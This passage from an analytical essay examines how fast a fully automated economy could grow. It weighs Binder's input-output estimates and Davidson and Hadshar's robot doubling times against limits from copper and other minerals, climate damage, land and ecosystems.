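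Energy output would thus grow by an average of about 17 percent a year during the first doubling, well below the threshold for explosive growth, and by about 35 percent a year during the second. Reinvesting more than 70 percent of output barely speeds up growth, because the factories that make capital goods are already running at full capacity. Taking apart existing buildings and equipment saves a few months at most, because people still need most of those buildings and machines, and a block of flats contains few parts that a steel mill can use.

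Binder also worked through a simpler case in which investors divert some of the present economy's output into a self-contained automated industry that reinvests everything it makes. If they diverted 13 percent of GDP, about what the US now puts into structures, equipment and housing, total output would double in roughly five years. If they diverted 0.1 percent, it would double in about twelve. Investing less delays exponential growth but doesn't lower its eventual rate. A few enthusiastic investors could therefore start this growth, provided that the machines could run without people and nobody took the profits out.

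### Older and leaner methods

Today's production methods suit an economy in which labour is expensive and capital is cheap, and full automation would reverse that. In the last stage of the work that relies only on known methods, Binder asked how much faster the economy could grow by changing which of them it uses.

Much of what firms buy is for their employees. Mines need offices, driver's cabs and payroll systems only because people work there. Removing such things raises the maximum rate, with lags included, from 0.68 to 0.88 a year. Binder then assumed that AI would manage the average plant more like the best ones, and that firms would build cheaper machines with shorter lives and use more robot labour and less specialised machinery. All these changes together raise the rate to between 1.28 and 1.41 a year.

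Older production methods could allow even faster growth. The Von Neumann growth rate of the US economy has more than halved since 1947, because firms have replaced workers with machines and now tie up more capital for each unit of output. Once robots are cheap, a 1947 steel mill with fifty workers and little machinery could be a better investment than a 2017 mill with five workers and a lot of machinery. Binder let his model choose among methods from 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 and 2017 for 97 products that were similar enough to compare. When this is combined with the other changes, except for extra labour, which the older methods already include, the rate reaches 1.69 to 1.84 a year.

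Binder's central range is 1 to 2 a year, which means doubling every four to eight months. The best-supported figure is 1.12. Its calculation removes only what human workers need and uses old methods only for products that can be compared in physical units, such as tonnes. The wider comparisons use sales adjusted for inflation, so some of the apparent gain may come from mistakes in adjusting for quality. These rates assume full reinvestment, and Binder did not recalculate the effect of depletion for the new methods.

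### Davidson and Hadshar's robot doubling times

Davidson and Hadshar (2025) make a much simpler calculation in *The Industrial Explosion*, a note from the research group Forethought that they call rough. They expect physical growth to speed up in three stages, as AI first directs human workers, then runs factories in which robots build more robots, and finally controls microscopic machines.

The first stage could raise physical output about tenfold, on their estimate. This assumes that workers become twice as productive, firms become three times as productive, and the manual workforce doubles as office workers lose their jobs and move into manual work. Some of these gains seem too generous. By Binder's count, AI could close only about a third of the measured productivity gap between plants, since the rest reflects factors such as location, pricing and measurement error. A tenfold rise in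 output would also need far more materials and energy, which the estimate leaves out.

Davidson and Hadshar estimate the initial doubling time for the robot stage in two ways. One compares the value factories add in a year with the value of their plant and equipment. For US manufacturing in 2022 this ratio was about 48 percent, so it would take about two years to produce as much capital as it used. Running factories day and night and using AI to manage them better would shorten this to about a year.

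The other method estimates how soon a robot could pay for itself. A manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works three times as many hours and is twice as productive would earn $240,000, so a robot that costs $100,000 would pay for itself in five months. But that price covers only a small part of the factory's cost, because the owner expects to use the factory for about ten years. If robots had to double every year, they would have to pay for new factories much sooner, and building those factories quickly would cost extra. These effects lengthen the doubling time to between one and two years, and using cheaper AI labour to make the robots brings it back to about one. Davidson and Hadshar trust this method less than the comparison of factory values. They describe the result as about a year in some places and "a few years" in another, which suggests how uncertain it is.

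Binder's result agrees with Davidson and Hadshar's, but it is only partly independent confirmation. They credit Binder and a colleague with suggesting the comparison of factory values, which is in effect Binder's calculation with a single industry. A single-industry calculation cannot capture a bottleneck in power or steel. Binder's input-output version can, so it is more a test of their figure than a repetition of it.

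Doubling the number of robots does not double output either. The number of industrial robots in the world last doubled in six years, with little visible effect on growth, because robots do only a small share of the work. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) makes a similar calculation from the return on investing in robots and concludes that doubling times of months could be possible. It adds that robots could multiply faster than reinvesting their own earnings would allow, because outside investors would invest heavily in such a profitable industry. This would speed up the growth in robots at first, but the economy as a whole could not grow faster in the same way, because it has no outside investors.

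Davidson and Hadshar add that this growth would accelerate. In many industries, costs fall as cumulative production rises. They estimate that the number of robots would double one to five times before the cost of making one halved, which would double the growth rate. If halving the cost takes three doublings and the first three take a year each, the next three would take six months each and the three after that three months each. The number of robots would then rise 512-fold in a little over five years, compared with nine years at a constant growth rate. They suggest that doubling times could eventually fall to days or weeks, since fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks. But they warn that the calculation covers only robots, and that any other kind of equipment whose cost fell more slowly could slow overall growth.

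They leave out natural resources, arguing that no shortage has ever capped GDP growth. A commenter objected that people spent most of history at the limit of what their land could feed. The commenter roughly estimated that output has grown between 10,000-fold and 100,000-fold over the past 10,000 years, so it would be surprising to hit a resource limit within the next tenfold increase but not within the next thousandfold. The reply was that a faster-growing economy also has more labour and machines to obtain resources with. That is true if obtaining them mostly takes labour and machines, and it is why Binder's calculation, which includes the machines, is more informative than the historical argument.

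### Would robots be good enough and cheap enough?

All these results assume that industry is already fully automated. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) estimates that existing robots can perform three quarters of the physical tasks in US jobs, though mostly in limited settings, and are cheap enough to compete with people on only 0.3 percent of job tasks. If prices keep falling as they have in the past, that 0.3 percent will take 40 years to reach 10 percent.

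Binder replies that robots have been expensive to use because they could not see or think, so engineers had to program every motion in advance. Surgeons and divers' support crews have done skilled work through remote-controlled machines for decades, which suggests that the hardware is adequate if something competent controls it. An AI that could do every remote job would have the necessary skills, and mass production could cut the price of a humanoid robot to that of a car or less. A $30,000 robot that worked around the clock in place of labour costing $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks.

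Past price trends are a poor guide to a world with such an AI, because they come from machines without one. But Anthropic's figures show how large a change Binder's starting point requires. His hypothetical robot costs $30,000, does the work of four people, and is competent at everything from welding to repairing a pump in a flooded basement. AI that replaced office workers but left robots as they are now would not start this kind of growth.

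AI might be unable to automate a few tasks. Like Erdil and Besiroglu, Binder assumes that displaced workers would take up the remaining tasks, so if people still had to do one task in 20, output could grow 20-fold before workers ran short. At a growth rate of 0.59 a year, this would take about five years. Nearly the whole workforce would have to retrain and move into industrial work, so 20-fold is a maximum, but even a quarter of that would be more than two doublings. The tasks that matter are also fewer than they seem, because an economy that builds machines can grow whether or not AI replaces doctors or babysitters.

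### What fixed recipes hide

The equation assumes that every industry keeps using its inputs in the same proportions (an elasticity of substitution of zero). This makes the result conservative in one respect, since real firms would switch from copper to aluminium when copper became expensive. But it also requires a large extrapolation, because the tables record the average input per dollar of output in an economy that was growing slowly, and Binder applies them to one in which machinery's share of output is 16 times as large. Leontief's success with steel in 1950 involved a much smaller extrapolation.

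Commenters on the series were most worried about chips. One commenter thought doubling the output of advanced semiconductors every year might be the main bottleneck, and asked why extra spending would overcome the long lead times in such a complicated industry. Binder replied that chips make up only a small part of the capital a fast-growing economy needs, even if they cost far more than he assumes, and that manufacturers could expand production of less advanced chips more easily than production of the most advanced ones. He conceded that a larger industry might contain a hidden shortage and said he had not examined the question in detail.

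The growth rate depends mainly on how much capital each industry needs, and the data on this are coarse. The tables distinguish 398 industries by what they buy, but the official figures for machines and buildings cover only about 70 groups, so Binder gives each industry the average capital needs of its group. A chip factory therefore counts as an ordinary electronics plant, and the few specialised machines it can't do without do not appear separately. The dollar value of electronics output can double even if the output of one of these machines does not. The calculation also treats the US as a closed economy, so products that the country mostly imports have to come from domestic factories that may not exist.

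If leading chips limited growth, the size of the effect would depend on how many chips robots and data centres needed. On Binder's central estimate, computing is a small cost, and an economy with ten times his computing and robot costs still grows quickly. But during a physical shortage, no amount of money would buy more chips for a time. A shortage would probably delay the early doublings, when robots first need large amounts of computing, more than it would lower the eventual growth rate.

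### Who would invest, and who would buy?

The Von Neumann growth rate requires every industry to expand in exactly the right proportion. In the model of the transition, a planner with perfect foresight arranges this. A real investor would have to build a steel mill for robot factories that somebody else had not yet started. Binder expects high returns to coordinate most of this expansion, as investors bid machinery and building workers away from other uses and prices of physical goods rise. Coordination through prices involves mistakes and delays, however. Binder accepts that investors may take time at first to move capital towards rapid growth, but his estimate of four to five years doesn't include that initial period.

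Several commenters, including Samuel Hammond, doubted there would be enough consumers for all the output. One suggested that as long as people stayed in control, growth could be no faster than their desire for more things. Others answered that states could put unlimited amounts into an arms race. The first commenter replied that a military contest or a solar system full of statues was hardly a normal continuation of today's economy.

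Ordinary demand would probably last for a while. Binder estimates that giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. A tenfold increase takes about four years at a rate of 0.59, or seven at 0.32. But poorer people would need income to buy these goods, and full automation would take away their wages. Once that demand was met, growth would depend increasingly on whether the owners of the machines wanted more machines. Binder thinks rivalry between firms and between countries would make them want more, and that any country that held back would soon face one that had kept expanding. This is plausible for military powers, but input-output tables cannot support a prediction about politics.

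The rate is also not a forecast of GDP growth. Binder measures physical output because the prices needed to calculate GDP would change radically. Once the economy reaches its fastest-growing mix of industries, they all grow at the same rate, so their combined growth is the same whatever prices are used. Before then, machinery may double in months while electricity takes four years, so the growth of total output depends on how much weight each receives. GDP would also include haircuts, childcare and other services that people prefer to get from people, which might hardly grow at all.

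### An upper bound for one technology

*The AI Industrial Explosion* calls its result a conservative lower bound because better technology would allow faster growth. For any given set of methods, however, the result is an upper bound, since an economy that invests badly, consumes more or automates only in part will grow more slowly. The present US economy would have a maximum growth rate of about 0.6 a year if labour were free, but its actual rate is 0.02.

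A forum user who reposted *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026), an interview with Binder, commented that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion to be possible "but say very little about its likelihood". Binder goes further and writes that anyone who forecasts slow growth is implicitly forecasting that full automation will not happen. This is too strong, since an economist could expect full automation and still think that owners would consume most of the proceeds, that governments would restrict the build-out or that robots would remain expensive for decades. But his calculation does make the common objection that factories could not copy themselves fast enough for explosive growth much weaker. If machines could do all industrial work at the price he assumes, factories could reproduce that quickly, at least until energy or materials became much harder to obtain.

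Moll and Imas argue against double-digit growth only for the next 10 to 15 years and take no position on 2080 or 2100. Binder says nobody knows whether AI capable of all human work will arrive in 2030 or 2050. If full automation came in 2030, energy output in his model would double by about 2034 and again by 2037, which would contradict Moll and Imas if GDP grew at a similar pace. If it came in 2050, both could be right, because the growth would fall outside the period Moll and Imas cover.

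## Minerals and falling ore grades

Factories can copy themselves at the rates Binder calculates only if mines supply metal fast enough. That supply depends on how metals occur in the Earth's crust and on how quickly people can open new mines.

### Grade, reserves and resources

An ore's grade is the percentage of its weight made up of the metal miners want. Producing a tonne of copper takes 100 tonnes of ore at a grade of 1 percent and 200 tonnes at 0.5 percent, plus somewhat more because processing loses some of the metal. Miners have to dig up, haul and grind all of it, so halving the grade roughly doubles the energy and equipment they need per tonne of copper. They also have to clear away waste rock to reach the ore. The geologist Brian Skinner (1979), in *Earth resources*, puts the waste at about 2.5 tonnes for each tonne of ore in a typical open-pit copper mine.

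Smelting doesn't get harder in the same way. Mills first separate the copper mineral from the ground-up rock, which gives a concentrate of up to 30 percent copper, and the smelter receives much the same concentrate however poor the ore was. Skinner's figures, which he took from a 1974 calculation, amount to

energy per kilogram of copper = 47 + 54 / grade

in megajoules, with the grade in percent. The 47 is for smelting and refining, and the rest is for mining and milling. Halving the grade from 0.7 to 0.35 percent therefore raises the total by about 60 percent.

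Reserves are the metal in deposits that companies have identified and could extract profitably at current prices and with current technology. Resources are a much wider category that includes deposits too poor or too remote to mine today. Flanagan (2026), in *Copper*, the US Geological Survey's latest annual summary, puts world reserves at 980 million tonnes and 2025 mine output at 23 million. Those reserves would last about 43 years at that rate, but this is a poor estimate of when copper will run out, because exploration and higher prices keep turning resources into reserves. Flanagan also reports 1.5 billion tonnes in identified resources and an estimated 3.5 billion in deposits still undiscovered in 2015. Together they would last more than 200 years at the 2025 rate.

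### Skinner's mineralogical barrier

Skinner argued that miners can't simply keep moving to slightly poorer ore. Iron, aluminium, silicon, magnesium and titanium each make up more than 0.1 percent of the continental crust and form their own minerals in many rocks. Copper, lead, zinc and tin each make up less than 0.01 percent. In ordinary rock, their atoms are scattered through the crystals of common minerals, where they replace atoms of similar size, as lead replaces potassium in mica. Most scarce metals form separate minerals only where an unusual geological process has concentrated them to about 0.1 percent.

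A mill can grind copper ore and float out the grains of copper mineral. Copper atoms scattered through mica don't form such grains, so a processor would have to break down the mica chemically. Skinner estimated, from the energy needed to extract aluminium from clay, that this would take about ten times as much energy as processing ordinary ore of the same grade. Common rock also contains much less copper, so going from 0.1 percent ore to 0.01 percent rock would raise the energy needed about a hundredfold, a jump known as the mineralogical barrier. Producing today's copper output from such rock would take roughly twice humanity's current total energy use.

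Trammell and Korinek's point that rare-earth metals occur throughout the crust is therefore less reassuring than it sounds. By Skinner's rough estimate, only 0.001 to 0.01 percent of the scarce metal in the crust is in ore minerals. But nobody has produced copper from mica, and his energy figure is a long extrapolation from clay with 16 percent aluminium to mica with 0.3 percent copper. There may also be sources intermediate between ore minerals and common minerals like mica. Skinner mentions lumps of manganese oxide on the deep-sea floor, some of which contain 1.5 percent copper. The best-known field, in the Pacific, holds about 230 million tonnes of copper, or ten years of present output.

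### Copper in a growing economy

The average grade of mined copper ore has fallen from about 2 percent in 1900 to about 0.5 percent, according to Binder. S&P Global's *Copper in the Age of AI* (2026) reports a fall in South America from 1.3 percent in 2000 to 0.7 percent. World copper output kept growing because better machinery and methods more than made up for the poorer ore.

Binder estimates how much further the grade would fall if the economy grew and its need for copper grew in proportion. He reasons that nearly all the copper ever mined, about 800 million tonnes, is still in use, so doubling the capital stock would require mining about the same amount again. The table's equipment figures use his assumption that mining costs rise in inverse proportion to the grade. The energy figures use Skinner's numbers, so they assume 1970s technology throughout.

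| Source of copper | Grade | Ore per tonne of copper | Mining equipment per tonne (today = 1) | Energy per kilogram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mines in 1900 | 2% | 50 t | – | 73 MJ |
| Mines today | 0.5% | 200 t | 1 | 154 MJ |
| Economy twice as large | 0.37% | 270 t | 1.35 | 192 MJ |
| Five times as large | 0.25% | 400 t | 2.0 | 262 MJ |
| Ten times as large | 0.15% | 670 t | 3.3 | 405 MJ |
| Common rock | 0.01% | 10,000 t | – | 56,000 MJ |

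The estimate for a tenfold economy is the weakest. By Binder's reasoning, that economy would need another 7.2 billion tonnes of copper, well above the 5 billion that Flanagan reports in known and undiscovered deposits combined. Binder says the extrapolation probably breaks down around that scale. But he overstates how much copper is still in use. S&P Global puts it at a little over 450 million tonnes, so much of the copper people have mined is already in landfills or otherwise lost. If a growing economy stopped losing copper, it could expand tenfold with about 4 billion tonnes more.

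In Binder's model, even tripling the cost of mining copper would slow growth only slightly, because mining makes up only about 4 percent of the supply chain for investment goods. He finds that poorer metal ores lower the maximum growth rate from 0.79 to about 0.77 a year. Most of the slowdown from depletion comes from oil and gas. Unlike copper, which stays in buildings and machines, most oil is burned. He estimates that doubling the capital stock would use up 700 billion to 1,000 billion of the 1,500 billion barrels of oil still recoverable, so a fivefold expansion would have to run mainly on something other than oil.

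#### Opening mines fast enough

The rate of mining is a more immediate problem than the quantity or grade of the remaining ore. If the world economy adds 30 percent to its buildings, machines and power lines in one year and builds them as it does now, it needs 30 percent more copper in use, or about 135 million tonnes. That is nearly six times what the world's mines now produce in a year. A boom concentrated on heavy industry could need less copper by putting off new housing, since building construction takes 42 percent of the copper used in the US. But even a third of the 135 million tonnes would be twice the mines' annual output.

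New mines take about 17 years to go from discovery to first production, according to *Acid test* (2026), a report by the trade site Mining.com. Exploration, feasibility studies, permits and financing take up much of that time, and AI or determined governments could shorten all of them. Still, most mines that open in the next ten years will be on deposits companies already know about. Binder's allowance for depletion covers poorer ore, but his average six-month lag for buildings is far too short for a new mine under present conditions.

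Forecasters expect copper to run short even without explosive growth. The International Energy Agency (IEA 2026) projects that mines will fall about 25 percent short of requirements in 2035, based on the projects now planned. A year earlier it had projected a shortfall of 30 percent, or 40 percent with aggressive climate policies, according to The Deep Dive's *IEA Warns Copper Supply to Face 30% Deficit by 2035*. S&P Global expects demand to rise from 28 million tonnes in 2025 to 42 million in 2040. It expects mines to supply 22 million tonnes by then, including planned projects weighted by how likely they are to go ahead, and recycling to supply another 10 million, which leaves a gap of 10 million tonnes.

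The IEA expects copper demand to grow by about 7 million tonnes by 2040, half the increase S&P Global expects. Google and mining companies including BHP and Rio Tinto supported the S&P Global study. Miners benefit when investors expect scarcity, though S&P Global says the analysis is its own. In a shortage, prices would rise until some buyers used less copper and some mines produced more, so neither projected supply gap is a prediction that buyers will go without a quarter of their copper.

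*Acid test* cites an IEA estimate that copper needs $310 billion of investment through 2040. That is about 0.02 percent of world output a year, so money is not the main obstacle.

### Abundant metals and by-products

Steel dominates the fast-growing economy in Binder's model, and iron ore is plentiful. The poorest iron ores contain about half as much iron as the richest, so he estimates that extracting ten times as much iron would raise the equipment needed per tonne by at most 40 percent. Aluminium makes up 8 percent of the Earth's crust, and producers could extract it from clay if bauxite, their current source, ran short. Electricity is the main limit on aluminium, since smelting takes about 15 megawatt-hours a tonne. Nickel is more like copper, and its equipment needs rise about 1.5-fold in an economy twice as large and 2.5-fold in one five times as large.

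Other metals have hardly any mines of their own. Gallium is twice as common in the crust as lead, but its atoms fit so easily into aluminium minerals that it almost never forms its own, as Skinner explains. Producers recover it while processing aluminium and zinc ores. Tellurium comes mostly from copper and lead processing, and cobalt from copper and nickel mines. Once every suitable refinery recovers gallium, a higher price brings little more of it, because nobody will double aluminium production to get a metal worth far less in total than the aluminium.

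Rare-earth metals occur together in fixed proportions, and dysprosium, which helps magnets withstand heat, is a tiny part of the mix. Binder estimates that producers who needed much more dysprosium might have to mine 50 to 100 times its weight in other rare earths and throw most of them away.

These metals also show how misleading a cost share can be. The IEA calculates that tripling the price of rare earths would add only 0.1 percent to the cost of a car. Yet when China restricted exports of seven of them in April 2025, some carmakers had to cut or temporarily stop production. That shortage was political, but a boom that outran supply would also leave factories without the rare-earth magnets they need.

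### Substitution, recycling, discovery and redesign

Aluminium is the most important substitute for copper. An aluminium cable needs about 1.6 times the cross-section to carry the same current, but it weighs half as much, so one tonne of aluminium replaces two of copper. On Skinner's energy figures, replacing a tonne of copper would take about as much energy as producing it from today's mines, even if the aluminium came from ordinary clay. Most of the electrical industry would therefore switch to aluminium long before anyone mined common rock for copper.

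Switching from copper to aluminium is harder where space is tight. S&P Global reports that thick aluminium cables can block the airflow between densely packed AI servers, and that copper also conducts heat better. Copper also has the advantage in underground power lines and high-capacity transformers. In the example of 30 percent growth, replacing the roughly 110 million tonnes of copper that mines could not supply would take 55 million tonnes of aluminium a year, about three quarters of what the world now makes, and smelting it would take more than 800 terawatt-hours of electricity.

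Recycled copper is as good as new, but a fast-growing economy has little old copper to recycle. If products last 30 years and recyclers recover half the copper in them, which is roughly today's rate, then

share of demand met by old scrap = 0.5 / (1 + g)^30

where g is the yearly growth of copper use. The share is 21 percent if use grows by 3 percent a year, 3 percent if it grows by 10 percent, and 0.02 percent if it grows by 30 percent. Perfect recovery would only double these figures. The IEA's estimate that recycling could reduce the need for new copper mines by 40 percent by 2050, which it gives on the IEA's critical minerals page, assumes a world that meets its climate pledges while growing at something like normal speed. Official recycling rates can also mislead. Flanagan reports that scrap provides about 30 percent of the US copper supply, but more than four fifths of that scrap is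 offcuts from factories.

Companies could also look harder for new deposits. They found 389 million tonnes of copper from 2000 to 2010 but only 120 million from 2010 to 2020, according to S&P Global. This was partly because they searched less, as exploration budgets in 2025 were half their 2012 peak. They have had more success around existing mines, which have added 400 million tonnes to reserves and resources since 2005. Expanding these mines is usually quicker than opening new ones, though the cost per tonne of added capacity has risen 65 percent since 2020.

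Redesign can remove a scarce metal altogether. Many car batteries now contain no cobalt, and optical fibre has replaced copper in telephone networks. But some substitutes perform much worse. Ferrite magnets need no rare earths but store about a tenth as much magnetic energy as the best rare-earth magnets, so a robot that used them would need larger and heavier motors. S&P Global thinks many industries have already made the easy cuts in copper use.

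### Which metals could slow growth, and when

Copper could slow an AI boom within a decade, because mines and aluminium smelters would take years to catch up with demand. Gallium, dysprosium and other minor metals could also slow it, although the quantities are small enough for a few new refineries to make a large difference. The geology of copper and nickel starts to matter more after two or three doublings of the economy, when mining costs would be two or three times as high. Iron and aluminium ores are unlikely to limit growth even in an economy ten times as large.

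A growth model that gave copper a fixed total would wrongly predict that production needing copper would stop abruptly. With output rising by 30 percent a year, mines in the model would exhaust today's reserves in under ten years and all 5 billion tonnes of estimated resources in about 16. Past attempts to infer such totals have gone badly. *Peak Nothing* (Rustad, 2011) examined 17 raw materials using the logistic model, in which growth slows steadily as extraction approaches a fixed limit. Many of them followed that pattern for a time, but then production sped up again, so the apparent limits did not hold. Metal prices also fell in the 1980s, as the economist Julian Simon had bet the biologist Paul Ehrlich they would.

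It is better to let the cost of each tonne rise with the total already mined:

cost per tonne = smelting cost + mining cost today × (grade today / grade now being mined)

The model also needs a maximum copper price for each use, set by the cost of switching to aluminium or another substitute. This maximum should be higher in a server hall than on an overhead power line. Mining capacity should be a separate quantity that grows only after a construction lag. Without that lag, a model can triple the price of copper and still let the economy buy six times as much the next year.

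## Climate, land, ecosystems and waste heat

Production can also limit later production by damaging the environment. Factories and power stations release carbon dioxide and heat, use land and water, and displace the ecosystems that farms and fisheries depend on. A growth model can represent this by letting past output reduce present output.

### Climate damage in growth models

Climate-economy models, also known as integrated assessment models, contain a loop in which output causes emissions, emissions cause warming, and warming lowers output. The best known is DICE, which the economist William Nordhaus developed around 1990. The latest version, by Barrage and Nordhaus (2024), in *Policies, projections, and the social cost of carbon*, amounts to

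output = (1 − damage) · (1 − cost of cutting emissions) · A · K^γ · L^(1−γ)

damage = 0.00345 · T²

where T is warming since 1765 in degrees Celsius. Warming of 3°C costs 3.1 percent of output, and 4.5°C costs 7.0 percent.

Damage of this size lowers the level of output but hardly slows explosive growth. A 7 percent loss of output cancels more than three years of growth at 2 percent a year, but only about three months at 30 percent.

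Fast growth would also bring warming sooner. If output grows by 30 percent a year and emissions per dollar fall by 1.5 percent a year, the initial rate in DICE, carbon dioxide emissions will rise by 28 percent a year from about 40 billion tonnes now. Each 1,000 billion tonnes warms the Earth by roughly 0.45°C, so these emissions would add about 0.9°C in ten years and 3.3°C in fifteen, some of it after a delay. After fifteen years, output would be 51 times its starting level, and the damage formula would remove less than 8 percent of it. Either climate change is a minor obstacle to explosive growth, or the formula doesn't work for growth this fast.

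### A climate model with AI in it

Ye, Tol and Wang (2026), in *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows*, add to the DICE model an AI industry with its own capital and workers. In their model, more AI speeds up technical progress, though ideas get harder to find, and raises capital's share of income as machines take over tasks. AI data centres emit more per dollar of capital than other industries, but AI applications help the rest of the economy emit less. AI also improves forecasting and planning, which reduces the damage from warming.

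The study compares AI that affects growth about as much as earlier information technology did with AI that works like a new industrial revolution. These are the results if climate policy stays as weak as it is now:

| | No extra AI | Like past information technology | Like an industrial revolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of output per head in 2100 | 1.8% | 2.1% | 4.1% |
| Emissions in 2100 (billion tonnes) | 62 | 76 | 111 |
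| Warming by 2100 | 3.4°C | 3.5°C | 4.2°C |
| Peak warming after 2100 | 5.4°C | 6.4°C | 6.9°C |
| Benefit of AI, as a permanent rise in consumption | – | 7.6% | 87% |
| Climate cost of AI, on the same scale | – | 1.6% | 23% |

Climate costs cancel about a fifth of AI's benefit in the slower case and a quarter in the faster one. With the best carbon tax, they cancel about 4 percent in the slower case and about 1 percent in the faster one. Climate policy also makes AI a better investment, because it protects the future economy in which AI would be used. In the faster case, the best share of output to invest in AI in 2100 is 5.1 percent under weak policy and 12.7 percent if governments hold warming to 2°C.

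These results depend heavily on the damage formula. When Ye and colleagues replace it with two published alternatives, climate costs in the slower case cancel 5 percent of AI's benefit under one and 106 percent under the other, which would make AI a net loss. The emissions are also extrapolated a long way, from 0.22 billion tonnes a year for AI to about 40 billion from computing alone in 2100 in the faster case, as much carbon dioxide as the whole world emits now.

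Even in the faster case, output per head grows 4.1 percent a year and doubles in 17 years, which is far from explosive growth. The model has no separate energy input, so it includes emissions from AI but not the possibility that electricity shortages limit AI.

*Efficiency vs Demand in AI Electricity* (Kim, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) adds AI computing to GCAM, a detailed model of energy, land and climate, in which AI competes with other users for electricity. AI's electricity use equals the amount of computing multiplied by the energy used per operation. If that energy per operation stays constant, US AI data centres use about 420 terawatt-hours in 2030 and 830 in 2050, roughly a tenth of the country's electricity.

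In these simulations, varying buyers' sensitivity to the price of computing changes electricity use by less than 5 percent. The assumed response to income matters much more. The baseline assumes that demand for AI computing rises by 2.5 percent for every 1 percent rise in income, and raising that figure to 3.5 increases mid-century electricity use by about 150 percent. Even 2.5 is above the range of 1.6 to 2.0 that Kim and colleagues derive from comparable services. Economic growth is an input to GCAM, so the model can estimate how much electricity a given boom would need, but not whether AI would speed up growth or a power shortage would slow it down.

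### How economists estimate climate damage

One method of estimating the economic effects of warming compares a country's output in unusually hot and unusually cool years. *A Guide to Macroeconomics and Climate Change* (Bilal and Stock, 2025) reports that such studies typically find that an extra 1°C lowers output by 1 to 3 percent within a year or two. Another method adds up separate estimates for farming, deaths from heat and other effects. Barrage and Nordhaus started with a loss of 1.6 percent at 3°C, based on a survey of published studies. They added 1 percentage point for tipping points, such as melting ice sheets, and half a point, by their own judgment, for effects that the studies leave out.

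A single hot year is poor evidence about a permanently hotter climate. Warming does modest damage if it lowers output once, but the damage compounds if it lowers the growth rate. Bilal and Stock cite a study that applied both assumptions to the same evidence and estimated the damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide at $33 under the first and $220 under the second. They favour a lasting loss in the level of output, but add that a few decades of data can't establish what happens over a century.

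Estimates of climate damage also depend on whether economists measure local or global temperature. Studies of local temperature imply a long-run loss of about 3 percent of output per degree. Adrien Bilal and Diego Känzig used global temperature, which includes the oceans that drive storms and other extreme weather, and estimated a loss of 22 percent. Lemoine, Hausman and Shrader (2025) argue in *A Guide to Climate Damages* that no method can do three things at once: avoid relying on one particular economic model, use evidence from something like a natural experiment, and measure the effect of permanent, worldwide warming that people expect.

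Emmerling, Waidelich and colleagues (2026), in *When Forecasts Meet Reality*, tested climate damage formulas against past economic growth. They took the IMF's past growth forecasts, which ignore unusual weather, subtracted the damage each formula implied, and checked whether the result was closer to actual growth. The best formulas removed about 6 percent of the forecast error, mostly by lowering forecasts that were already too optimistic on average. The most severe formulas implied that output shrank in several countries where it didn't. This is evidence against those formulas' short-run estimates, but it doesn't establish how much damage several more degrees of warming would cause.

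Data from a single country can also strongly affect estimates of climate damage. In December 2025, researchers at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK) withdrew a prominent study of climate damage after other scientists found problems in it (PIK, *Authors retract Nature study on economic damages from climate change*, 2025). Critics had found that removing Uzbekistan cut the projected loss of output in 2100 from about 62 percent to 23 percent, according to Fox News' *Rick Perry calls Democrats’ net-zero climate plan ‘craziness’*.

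Explosive growth would make all these problems worse. Barrage and Nordhaus calibrated their formula for warming of up to 4°C and warn against using it beyond that. At 10°C, it gives a loss of only one third of output. It also has no term for the speed of warming, although 3°C in 15 years would leave people and forests far less time to adjust than 3°C in a century.

A much richer economy could protect itself better, with air conditioning, sea walls and indoor farms. Climate Impact Lab's *FlexDamage* (2026) therefore lets climate damage depend on income as well as temperature, but nobody has data on an economy 50 times richer than today's.

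The damage could be larger than these formulas imply because some goods are hard to replace with others. According to estimates that Bilal and Stock report, even moderate climate change would cut crop yields by more than 30 percent by 2100. Farming makes up about 4 percent of world output, so a proportional loss would be little more than 1 percent of output. A food shortage could do far more harm than that, because people can't replace food with software or other goods.

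### Land, water and ecosystems

A solar farm delivers roughly 10 watts per square metre of land, averaged over day and night. Supplying all the energy people now use, about 20 trillion watts, would take 2 million square kilometres, or perhaps half that, because electric motors and heat pumps waste less energy than engines and boilers. At that rate, solar farms would cover all 100 million square kilometres of habitable land once energy use was 50 to 100 times today's. Erdil and Besiroglu cite a 1,000-fold margin, but that figure includes sunlight over the oceans and would require panels to capture all the sunlight. Deserts and floating panels would add some room, but people also need land for food and forests.

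Water limits are mostly local. A data centre in a dry region may compete with farms for water, but its owner can build elsewhere or use air cooling, which takes more electricity. Some sites can also reuse their waste heat. *AI Data Centers and the Water Use Feedback Loop* (2026) cites an analysis of a university campus in which heat recovered from data centres supplied up to 40 percent of district heating, but adds that such projects work only where a suitable user is close by. Desalination can relieve water shortages, but it takes energy. At about 3.5 kilowatt-hours per cubic metre, desalinating enough water to replace all the fresh water people withdraw would take somewhat less than half the electricity the world now generates.

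Ecosystems are harder to replace. The Dasgupta Review, which the economist Partha Dasgupta led for the British government, treats the economy as part of nature and dependent on it. "We are part of Nature, not separate from it," it states in HM Treasury's *The Economics of Biodiversity* (2021). Forests, soils and fisheries are assets that regenerate if people don't use them too fast. The review's central condition, the Impact Inequality, describes overuse:

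N · y / α > G(S)

N is population and y is output per head, so N · y is total output. α measures how efficiently the economy turns nature's goods and services into output and deals with its waste. G(S) is how much nature regenerates each year, which depends on its remaining stock, S. When the left side is larger, the stock shrinks.

The Royal Society's summary of *The Economics of Biodiversity* quotes the review's estimate that maintaining current living standards would take 1.6 Earths. To restore the balance with today's output and natural stock, α, the efficiency with which the economy uses nature, would have to rise by 60 percent. If output also grew by 30 percent a year, α would have to grow by a further 30 percent a year. The condition shows how fast efficiency must improve for a given rate of growth, but it doesn't determine either rate. An economy can also grow for years while it runs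 down its forests and soils. The figure of 1.6 Earths is a rough guide, because more than half of the footprint behind it is the forest that would be needed to absorb carbon dioxide. Clean energy could remove most of that part without protecting any species.

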